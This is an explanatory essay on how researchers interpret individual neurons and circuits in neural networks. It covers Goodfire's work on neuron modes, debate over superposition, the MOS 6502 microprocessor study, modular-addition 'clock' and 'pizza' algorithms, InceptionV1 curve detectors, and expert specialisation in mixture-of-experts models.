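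The position where a neuron fires is a poor guide to what made it fire, so someone who reads only the highlighted word in an example may miss the cause. Arora and colleagues took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and traced their 20 strongest firings in a sample of web text. The eight preceding tokens explained a firing well only in the first three layers. A neuron's effects can also be distant. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a predicted token was at an earlier position than the prediction.

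*ADAG* then groups neurons with similar roles. If a is the similarity of two neurons' input attributions and b the similarity of their output contributions, with negative values set to zero, the similarity of their roles is

2ab / (a + b).

The two chemistry neurons that fire alike and write opposite vectors have a = 1 and b = 0, so they score 0. An ordinary average would give them 0.5. Arora and colleagues report that such pairs are common. When they used standard clustering methods that combine both lists, between 10% and 23% of the pairs within a group had opposite effects on every token measured. With the formula above, at most 0.1% did.

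For the questions about state capitals, the groups of neurons include "capital" and "say a capital". Neurons in the first respond to the request for a capital, and those in the second push the model towards naming one, but a topic label would be the same for both. Language models write one description of a group's inputs and another of its outputs, and a second model predicts the attributions from each. The automatic descriptions of inputs did about as well as human ones, with an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78, and those of outputs did better, at 0.81 against 0.65. However, for the inputs of the group "say Austin", the automatic description scored 0.44 and the human one 0.67, a difference that a single label with a single score would have hidden.

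Even so, a good output score shows only that a description predicts estimated effects on the prompts in the study. A separate experiment provides stronger evidence. *ADAG* found groups of neurons responsible for the effect of a prompt that tricks Llama into giving harmful medical advice, and steering those groups changed the model's behaviour.

### Sorting one neuron's firings

*ADAG* groups different neurons by role. The main idea of *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which the AI startup Goodfire published in November 2026, is to group the different firings of a single neuron. Tigges and colleagues look first at what the neuron does in the computation, and only second at how similar the texts that activate it are. For each strong firing, they trace the earlier neurons that drove it and the later neurons that used its output. These connections make up the firing's *subcircuit*, and firings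 with similar subcircuits form a *mode*.

An invented neuron shows how modes can differ from topics. Suppose it has an activation of 3.0 in each of these texts:

| Where the neuron fires | What drives it | What later neurons do with its output |
|---|---|---|
| "mercury", in a report on thermometers | neurons for metals | raise "poisoning" |
| "Mercury", in an article on the solar system | neurons for planets | raise "orbit" |
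| "quicksilver", in a history of alchemy | neurons for metals | raise "poisoning" |

Grouped by word, the firing on thermometers belongs with the one in the planetary article, but grouped by subcircuit, it belongs with the one on alchemy. The neuron adds the same vector to the stream each time, but the rest of the stream differs, so different later neurons respond. The neuron has a second mode in the planetary article, which its activations alone can't reveal because all three are equal.

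Tigges and colleagues applied this to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with AI agents doing much of the experimental work. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, and those with more than one mode had only a few. They describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic, including one for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. The neuron might have begun with the ending the two words share, "-ado", but a shared spelling on the input side would not make the two modes one role. They could be a single function if the neuron's output helped to complete the word in both cases, but they would be two if it helped to predict "Denver" in one case and "warning" in the other. The label "Colorado" would be accurate for most of the neuron's firings either way.

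Sorting firings by subcircuit has the same limits as attribution, including whatever attribution misses about attention. The number of modes also depends on how similar two subcircuits must be to count as the same, and a strict enough rule would make every firing its own mode.

### Which of Goodfire's figures concern function

The abstract of the paper gives several striking numbers, and they support quite different claims.

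| Result | What it tests | Could a mere topic label achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raises loss by 2.9% | Whether strong activations carry most of the effect | No label is involved |
| A judge predicts from a description whether a neuron fires, with 95% accuracy against random text | When the neuron fires | Yes |
| Simulated activations recover 73% of the damage that could be restored after ablation | When and how strongly it fires, weighted by the effect on the model | Partly |
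| Agents write text that activates neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens | What is enough to make the neuron fire | Sometimes |

The ablation is an intervention, so it gives evidence about function. On each token, Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest activations in the experts that the router had chosen and set the rest to zero. They found that, in normal running, neurons exert most of their influence on later layers when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range. This supports giving strong firings more weight when judging a label, a practice disputed in the case of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The ablation doesn't show what any of the remaining activations do.

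An average can also hide large increases in loss on a few tokens. If the model's loss is 2.0 per token, a rise of 2.9% is 0.058. That increase could be spread evenly, or it could come from a rise of 5.8 on one token in a hundred, which would make the correct token about 330 times less likely there. Weak activations may matter for reasoning, for example, since Tigges and colleagues restored it with "double-negative" activations, where both of a gated neuron's dot products are below zero.

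A wrong description can come close to the 95% figure. Suppose we label the neuron that detects the word "solvent" as "chemistry" and, as before, 90% of its firings are in passages about chemistry. Suppose also that it fires in half of the test passages, that the other half are random, and that 1% of random text is about chemistry. A judge who goes by the label will be right on 90% of the firings and 99% of the random passages, or 94.5% overall. If the random half were replaced with chemistry passages that don't contain the word, the judge would be right only 45% of the time. Detection against random text is a fair test of whether a description has the right general subject, but it provides little evidence about what the neuron computes.

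Simulation is a harder test. A model reads the description and guesses the neuron's activation on each token, in the range where the neuron fires strongly, and the guesses replace the real activations. If ablation raises the loss by 0.010, and at most 0.008 of this could be restored, a score of 73% means that the guesses restore about 0.006. The description "chemistry" would score badly for the "solvent" neuron, because the model would predict firing on the wrong words. Since the score is based on the loss of the network that contains the neuron, a wrong guess lowers it more when the activation has a larger effect on that loss.

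But the guesses only supply the number that multiplies the neuron's output vector, and the vector itself still comes from the network. The description "fires at 3.0 on passages about chemistry" would undo all of the damage for both chemistry neurons, even though they write opposite vectors. So the 73% is good evidence that the descriptions capture when these neurons matter, but evidence about what the neurons do has to come from the modes.

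The record-breaking texts are a form of altered input, and they show that the description contains something sufficient to drive the neuron. If a neuron responds to a subject, a topic label might be enough to write such a text, since the writer could use many words from that subject. For the "solvent" neuron, a writer given only a topic label would also have to happen to use the one word that matters.

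### How a neuron might come to have many inputs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* is the technical companion to an essay of October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who helped produce the field's early evidence as a co-author of *Zoom In*, argues in the essay that the field misread it. On this view, networks do not put unrelated concepts in the same neuron when they run short of neurons, or at least the standard examples fail to show that they do. What looks like arbitrary packing is mostly *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and adds others, each close to something it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

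Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese press account of the essay, gives a longer chain from an image model. A neuron that fires on rapeseed flowers might come to fire on other yellow things, round things, dogs in flowering fields and eventually broccoli. Anyone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call it polysemantic.

A plausible chain like this is weak evidence by itself, because enough steps can connect almost any two concepts. Someone can test the hypothesis by following a neuron through training, since the intermediate steps have to appear in the right order. A neuron that acquired "do it yourself" before "diy" would be a counterexample. Cammarata reports that the pattern has held wherever it was possible to follow neurons through training. It would help to know how often a judge finds an equally natural chain between two randomly chosen concepts.

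Image models offer a different test of superposition, which predicts that a network with too few neurons will start to mix unrelated things. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and found them legible at every size. Smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general instead of several for kinds of car. In the most extreme case that Leiphone describes, Cammarata cut a layer of 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. A single neuron for curves and rings replaced about ten detectors of curves at particular angles, and two neurons for round shapes replaced a larger set. If the network had packed concepts arbitrarily, these ten neurons should have been among the least readable anywhere. The result is good evidence about one early layer of an image classifier, where the concepts are simple and closely related, but weaker evidence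 about a language model's store of facts.

Recursive generalization, if it is right, explains how several things came to share a neuron, but not the neuron's present role. Later neurons might respond the same way to "diy" and "do it yourself", or they might use other information in the stream to distinguish the two and respond differently.

### The circuit that nothing reads

Cammarata uses circuit evidence most directly on the example that gave superposition its name, the car detector in *Zoom In* whose signal seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons. If the network was storing the car there, some later neuron must have weights that pick out this particular combination of dog neurons as a sign of a car. Cammarata went back to the circuit and reports that there is no such neuron.

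According to Leiphone, gradient tracing and ablation suggested that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera, and that they pass this signal to both the car circuit and the dog circuit. The label "dog" had come from images optimised to make the neurons fire. InceptionV1's training set has far more dogs than cars, so the optimisation tended to drift towards dogs. This made a property shared by cars and dogs look specific to dogs, and the only evidence against that interpretation came from how the signal was used later in the network.

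A circuit can correct this kind of mistake. The connection from cars to "dog" neurons was real, and the neurons did fire on dogs. The mistake was an assumption about what later layers did with their output. Failing to find a later neuron that uses the output is weaker evidence than finding one, because the search might have missed it, or the use might be spread over many neurons. Cammarata adds, though, that this was the only such circuit *Zoom In* showed, and knows of no second published example with the right structure. It was already uncertain how far *Toy Models of Superposition* applies to real networks, and it is now more uncertain.

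The cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55, has also been redescribed by Cammarata as a detector of V shapes, which are common to a cat's face and the front of a car. Leiphone adds that foxes' faces and jets of flame also excite it, while round things such as balls and wheels suppress it. Checking what suppresses the neuron makes this description better supported than one based on top examples alone. It still describes only what the neuron responds to, and a few hundred drawings of plain V shapes would be a good further test.

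### One main job for 90% of poles

Each neuron has two *poles*, one for positive activation and one for negative. Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in the small language model of Bricken and colleagues scored 0 out of 14 on their interpretability rubric, and OpenAI's project to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL counted about 1.7% as interpretable by its most generous measure.

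Some of the improvement comes from counting poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron, instead of whole neurons. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, 81% of neurons have one job on each side, and many of those would have two jobs in all. Counting poles is sensible for gated neurons, but people didn't count this way in 2020.

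The figure also depends on how weak an activation one includes. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and someone has to decide whether these responses serve the same function. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the number as only a rough guide. In smaller samples restricted to strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures.

The Titanic neuron also shows that firings can seem unrelated given the text before them but have something in common in what comes next. Some of its firings were flagged as unrelated to the ship by a tool that used only the preceding text. On inspection, the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next. Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron seldom adds two unrelated concepts at once also suggests that such firings may be related through the neuron's output.

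### What other researchers made of it

The essay was received enthusiastically online, but several specialists were less impressed. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

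Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, since one is about how much of a network's workings people can explain and the other is about how many poles have a single main job. Someone who knew the job of every neuron in the Dallas circuit would still have to work out how those neurons together pick Austin over Houston. Cammarata concedes that the finding is not a full solution and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

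Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where many more neurons write than there are dimensions, but not in the neurons themselves. The argument is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Some evidence comes from a method that splits a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in MLP layers than there are neurons. If Linsefors is right, a neuron can still be a clean unit while the directions it reads and writes overlap with many others. Someone tracing a circuit would then need to check the connections between neurons for crosstalk, even when each neuron has a good label.

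### More neurons per token in larger models

Goodfire's result on weak activations came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the same rise in loss, 2.9%, as a budget and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep on every token to stay within it. As models grow, the share falls. In the Gemma 3 family it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger model has 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number it needs rose about twentyfold. The same thing happened, less steeply, in the other families of dense models, meaning those without experts:

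| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Part of this rise may come from the budget. Larger models start with a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller absolute amount and a stricter limit. But this seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold rise.

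The study does not cover what single neurons mean, so it does not contradict the claim that they are legible. It is evidence against the hope, which the word "clean" could encourage, that only a handful of neurons matter at any moment. A full account of how the largest Gemma 3 model predicts one token might have to cover hundreds of thousands of activations. An attribution graph for a narrow question, such as why the model chose "Austin", can be far smaller, because most of those neurons contribute in the same way whatever the answer is.

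inneratom-ai also qualifies the original figure. Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, or 7.8%, but left alone a shared expert that processes every token. Counting that one, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all of them together, 12% were enough.

Neurons in experts look selective, with their strongest activations falling on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens that the router sends to their expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the inputs. A neuron that receives only tokens from computer code will have top examples about code, whatever it detects. It is unclear how far this applies to Goodfire's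 results, because inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. No study has yet tested the 90% figure directly.

### Which texts the circuits come from

Circuits and modes are properties of a network on particular inputs, so a neuron with one mode in web text may have a second in text left out of the dataset. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes this criticism of both Goodfire publications. People want interpretability mainly to explain and anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and an account that works on ordinary documents may not extend to those. The post proposes testing on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and similar documents emphasised in training, and jailbreaks.

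Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in BERT that a unit's label can change completely with the dataset. Modes should be less fragile, because they depend on which neurons connect to which, and the weights don't change with the dataset. But the weights only fix which routes are possible, and the text determines which of them the model uses. A route the model uses only during a jailbreak would not appear in any clustering of ordinary firings and would barely affect averages over common text.

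testingthewaters also suggests a simple minimum standard: an explanation should tell us more about what a model will do than we could learn by reading the prompt. Much of the evidence from detection would fail. If a neuron labelled "chemistry" fires in a passage about chemistry, a reader of the passage has learned nothing new. The Dallas graph does better. Nobody could tell from the question alone whether the model would work out the state or jump straight from the city to its answer, and the graph led to a correct prediction about what would happen when someone changed Texas to California.

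## Evidence from systems whose workings are known

One prediction from the Dallas graph was correct, but nobody has a complete account of the model to compare the rest of the graph with. Most labels have the same problem, so when two methods disagree about a unit in a language model, there is no known answer to check them against. Researchers can instead test their methods on a system that people already understand. A method that gives a wrong answer there can't be trusted on its own elsewhere, but a right answer is weaker evidence, because such systems are usually much smaller or tidier than a language model.

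### A microprocessor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Others had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so a computer could simulate each one. Jonas and Kording used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours", and simulated ten seconds of each game as it started up.

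Engineers understand this chip at every level. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders are part of a unit that does arithmetic on numbers held in registers. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out. A good method should recover at least part of this description.

To find out what single transistors respond to, Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on like a nerve cell's spike and plotted how often a transistor switched against the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A few transistors were strongly "tuned" to brightness, and by the usual standards each would have been labeled something like "bright pixels". But none of the five they show is directly related to the pixel's brightness. They think the tuning probably comes from differences between stages of the game, since both the picture and the chip's activity change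 with the stage.

Jonas and Kording also damaged the chip one transistor at a time, by forcing the transistor to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. The damage made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. About 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. Each of these 186 is part of something simple, such as an adder, that only one game needed while starting up, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording doubt that the result would carry over to other games.

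Some of the other analyses found real structure. One tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helped to predict later activity in another. It correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip collects results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Neither result explains how the chip processes an instruction, and the complete wiring diagram did not explain it either, although the simulation required it.

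Much of the trouble was that each game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned much more from damaging transistors if they had also controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running. Knowing in advance that such chips contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have searched for one.

The microprocessor study was aimed at neuroscience, and its comparison with trained networks holds only partly. Interpretability researchers also have the full wiring diagram, can record or switch off any component, and make the same inference when they judge a unit's role from the examples that activate it most strongly. But networks usually tolerate damage much better. About 44% of the chip's transistors were each essential to all three games, whereas removing one unit from an image classifier barely changes its average accuracy.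 Researchers can also choose inputs that isolate a computation, as with the questions about the colour of grass and its hex code. And a neuron writes a fixed vector whose direct effect on the logits they can calculate, while a transistor's output can't be interpreted apart from its gate. The study is therefore a strong warning about labels that rest on correlation or single ablations, but weak evidence that networks are as hard to understand as the chip was.

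### Adding on a circle

A network that learns one small task is closer to a language model than a chip is, and people can sometimes work out its whole computation. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 4 + 11 is 3. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised them, and much later began to get nearly all the other pairs right.

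The trained network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113, so that the number a becomes the angle wa. The embedding supplies the sine and cosine of wa and wb. The attention and MLP layers then combine them by two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

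Finally, the output weights give every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The wrapping takes care of itself, because a full turn brings an angle back to where it started.

The sum 4 + 11 on an ordinary clock can be worked out by hand. With k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 4 becomes 120° and 11 becomes 330°. The cosines are −0.5 and 0.866, and the sines are 0.866 and −0.5. The first identity gives the cosine of the sum as −0.433 + 0.433 = 0, and the second gives its sine as 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, so the angle is 90°, or 3 o'clock. The score for 3 is 1, the scores for 2 and 4 are 0.87, and the score for 9, opposite 3, is −1.

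With 113 numbers, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network mainly uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5 and this wrong one gets 1.4.

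Labelling the neurons from examples would be hard. The activation of the first neuron in the layer has a frequency of 42, meaning it rises and falls 42 times as one of the inputs runs from 0 to 112. The neuron's strongest examples are pairs of numbers with no obvious common property, but the waves are immediately visible in a plot over all pairs. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activation. The label "periodic with frequency 42" is accurate, but it doesn't identify the computation as addition, because a network could also use periodic neurons to subtract or to test whether two numbers are equal.

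The weights provide the information missing from the label. Nanda and colleagues in effect used vocabulary projection to get each neuron's effects on the logits of the 113 possible answers. For the 44 neurons with frequency 14, these effects are also almost entirely waves of frequency 14. Adding them up over the neurons gives the score in the last formula.

Interventions are consistent with this account. Replacing the activations of the 433 neurons with the values given by their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. The five frequencies correspond to ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a sine and a cosine for each. Keeping only those ten directions cut the loss by half. Removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 (ln 113) that a network would get by assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

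The formulas for the neurons include terms that aren't part of the sine or cosine of w(a + b). When Nanda and colleagues removed these terms from each neuron's activation, the loss fell by 77%. Part of what the neurons fire on therefore doesn't help the network, and a label that predicted every activation exactly would include that part too.

### Clock and pizza

Networks can share periodic structure and still use different algorithms, even for a task this simple. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) trained two similar networks to add numbers wrapping around at 59. One was an ordinary one-layer transformer, and the other had constant attention, so it always treated the two inputs equally. Both gave perfect answers and embedded the numbers on circles, but only the ordinary transformer added the angles as described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the *clock* algorithm.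 This algorithm needs to multiply a quantity from one input by a quantity from the other. Attention can do this because a head multiplies what it copies by a share that depends on the inputs.

The network with constant attention used another method, the *pizza* algorithm. It takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions, which lies inside the circle, and works out which slice the midpoint is in. For 4 and 11 on the ordinary clock, the midpoint is (0.183, 0.183). All pairs that add up to 3 have their midpoint on the same line through the centre, so this line identifies the answer. To find it, the network needs only absolute values, which a pair of ReLU neurons can compute, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The score for c is now approximately

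|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two inputs are, and it shrinks to zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle:

| Inputs | Right answer | Distance apart | Clock's score for it | Pizza's score for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 4 and 11 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 4 and 10 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

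The midpoint of 4 and 10 and the midpoint of 1 and 7 are both the centre of the circle, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish these pairs. A network can resolve this by running several copies of the algorithm at different frequencies.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to identify the algorithms. The logit of the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the inputs in the network with constant attention, but mostly did not in the ordinary transformer. They also compared the gradients of a logit with respect to the two inputs' embeddings. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the two gradients should be the same. Their average similarity was 99% with constant attention and 33% without. Then they kept one circle of the constant-attention network at a time and tried to predict all its logits. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation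 and the clock formula 75%. A researcher who knew only about the clock algorithm might have accepted 75% as a decent fit and attributed the rest to noise.

The same network contained three more circles, also visible in its embeddings. Alone, these gave 16.7% accuracy, compared with 99.7% for the three main circles. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles were useful early in training and then faded. A clear, regular structure can therefore remain in a network that hardly uses it.

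As attention was strengthened from one extreme to the other, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many runs used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Circular structure also appears in very different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same identities in an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures.

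Researchers now dispute whether clock and pizza are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied all the neurons of one representation as a group, across hundreds of circuits, and concluded that networks with and without trainable attention implement the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise proposes a single abstract algorithm that covers both. Part of the disagreement is about the level of description. Both procedures turn numbers into angles and find the angle of the sum, so at that level they are one algorithm. At a more detailed level, they differ in which pairs of numbers get the least confident answers, because only pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

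### Curve detectors and a handmade copy

Nobody knew in advance how InceptionV1 detects curves, but researchers have studied its curve neurons closely enough to use them as a reference case. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) expected to need a week to understand ten neurons in one layer and spent months. They point out that "this neuron detects curves" combines several claims. The neuron must respond to curves themselves and not to something that goes along with them, respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and have no important second function. They also claim that the ten neurons together cover all orientations.

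Most of the close work was on one neuron, 3b:379. Many of the images that excite it most are clocks, so its top examples could have earned it the label "clock". To find out what in an image caused the firing, the researchers multiplied the activations in the previous layer by the weights leading to the neuron, and drew a picture of the result. The cause was the curve. Their other evidence rules out further alternatives:

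| Evidence | Result | What it makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Images optimised to excite the neuron | Always curves, even when the method rewarded variety | A second, unrelated stimulus that excites the neuron as much |
| More than 800 images, labelled by one researcher who could not see the activations | Curves went with strong firing, and curves facing the wrong way with strong inhibition | A reading based on a few chosen examples |
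| Drawn curves | Activations up to 24 standard deviations above average; colour mattered little | Clocks, or any other particular object |
| Drawn corners | Weaker firing, which grew as the corner became rounder | A response to any shape at the right angle |
| Rotated photographs | As one neuron stopped firing, the next one started | Ten detectors of unrelated things |

The evidence is less clear for weak activations. The neuron fires on 11% of the cases in the dataset, mostly weakly, and curves and imperfect curves account for only 55% of its total activation. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this to noise and labelling errors, and they did find faint curves in many of the images that the researcher had labelled as having none. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve can also move the neuron's activation by several standard deviations.

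Besides this evidence about inputs, Olah and colleagues give evidence from the circuit. The curve detectors read mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors, through positive weights arranged in the shape of a curve. In the next layer, detectors of circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the curve detectors' output. Olah and colleagues say the neurons could still have a rare second use.

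As a final test of their understanding of InceptionV1's curve detectors, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, built their own, choosing the weights by hand. On drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, the handmade neurons behaved approximately like the natural ones. Jonas and Kording discuss a similar standard for brains, by which people understand a part once they can replace it with a synthetic one. This standard is demanding because a vague idea, such as "responds to round things", isn't enough to set even one weight. But a match on drawn curves tests only when the neurons fire, and two mechanisms can give the same answers, as clock and pizza do. Putting the handmade neurons into InceptionV1 in place of the natural ones tests more, because later layers then have to use their output.

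Later work has supported this account well, but not its choice of single neurons as the unit. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that a quite different kind of image network also builds curve detectors from line detectors. The ten neurons leave gaps between their orientations, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that fill them. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that both neurons and autoencoder features divide a continuous range of orientations into slices. Its method instead learns blocks of several directions, and a single block covers every orientation. The paper also explains that some curve neurons respond again to curves turned by 180° because they depend on a wave that repeats twice per full turn, much like the waves in the addition network. On this view, the labels of the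 ten neurons are still accurate, but the variable the network uses is orientation, and each neuron covers only part of its range.

### More than one explanation for the same network

In a small enough network, researchers can list every candidate explanation and count how many pass the usual tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this to test whether explanations are *identifiable*, meaning that only one meets a given standard. Its main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR is "at least one, but not both", and another is "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

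An even smaller invented network illustrates how doubt can arise. It has two neurons, with activations h and k, and its output is 3h − 4k:

| Inputs | h | k | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of them 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

h can be read as "at least one" when its value is above 0.5, and k as "both" when its value is above 1. With thresholds of 1.5 for h and 0.25 for k, h can instead be read as "both" and k as "at least one". Both readings fit every activation and the right algorithm. A researcher can decide between them by intervening. If both inputs are 0 and the researcher sets h to 2, the output is 6, which counts as a yes. That output is correct if h means "at least one" and wrong if it means "both".

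Méloux and colleagues found that interventions often fail to decide between competing explanations of what a network computes. They tested the two usual approaches on an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Starting from circuits, they found 85 parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest, and each part could be read as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways. Starting from algorithms, they searched the network for places that matched either of two candidates with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

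When the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced this number, but only up to about four gates. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These totals probably overstate the problem. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network with backups may contain both. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, so an explanation has little behaviour to match, whereas the explanation of the addition network has to match 113 logits for each of 12,769 input pairs. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not extend to language models, but argue that someone would then have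 to show why the problem goes away.

They also consider accepting many explanations, as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. That may be enough for steering. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities and make the same predictions. Another response is to demand more of an explanation, for example that it account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in their experiments. They favour checking an explanation against several different criteria, which is roughly how the case for the curve detectors works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific rival accounts of the computation. Comparing the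 pizza formula's 99% with the clock formula's 75% is a test of this kind.

Later work has examined the question in larger models. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that a careful analyst could defend either way, and found that the circuit changed with them. The circuits differed in function, so they were not just different descriptions of one mechanism. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that seemed to control a language model's answer to a question and tested every subset of each group. Alternative subsets that controlled the answer were common when the model was unsure and less common when it was confident. A likely reason is that the top two logits are close when a model is unsure, so many different small changes can reverse their order. If so, changing an uncertain answer by intervening on a neuron is weak evidence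 that the neuron has a special role in producing it.

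## A case where the evidence disagrees: topics, tokens and tasks in mixture-of-experts models

Different experts in a mixture-of-experts model process different tokens, and researchers have described this division of labour in three ways. Some see experts as specialists in a subject, such as biology or code. Others think experts respond to particular tokens, whatever the subject. Still others think they perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

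### Three methods and three descriptions

The subject description comes mainly from developers' reports on open models, which compare how often the router selects each expert for text from different sources. According to *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026), the reports on OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 found different experts active on different domains, while the report on Mixtral found little specialisation. The token description comes from studying which tokens each expert receives. OpenMoE's developers found that the router tended to send a token to the same experts whatever the context. The task description comes from studying each expert's output as well as its input.

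The same expert can appear to specialize in a topic or in a token, depending on how its selections are counted. Suppose the router sends an expert every closing brace in a collection of texts and nothing else, and 90% of these braces are in mathematics papers. The expert is a mathematics expert if we count by source and a brace expert if we count by token, and both counts are correct. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *SAE Interprets MoE* that counting by source treats every token of a mathematics problem as mathematics, even if most of the problem is a story.

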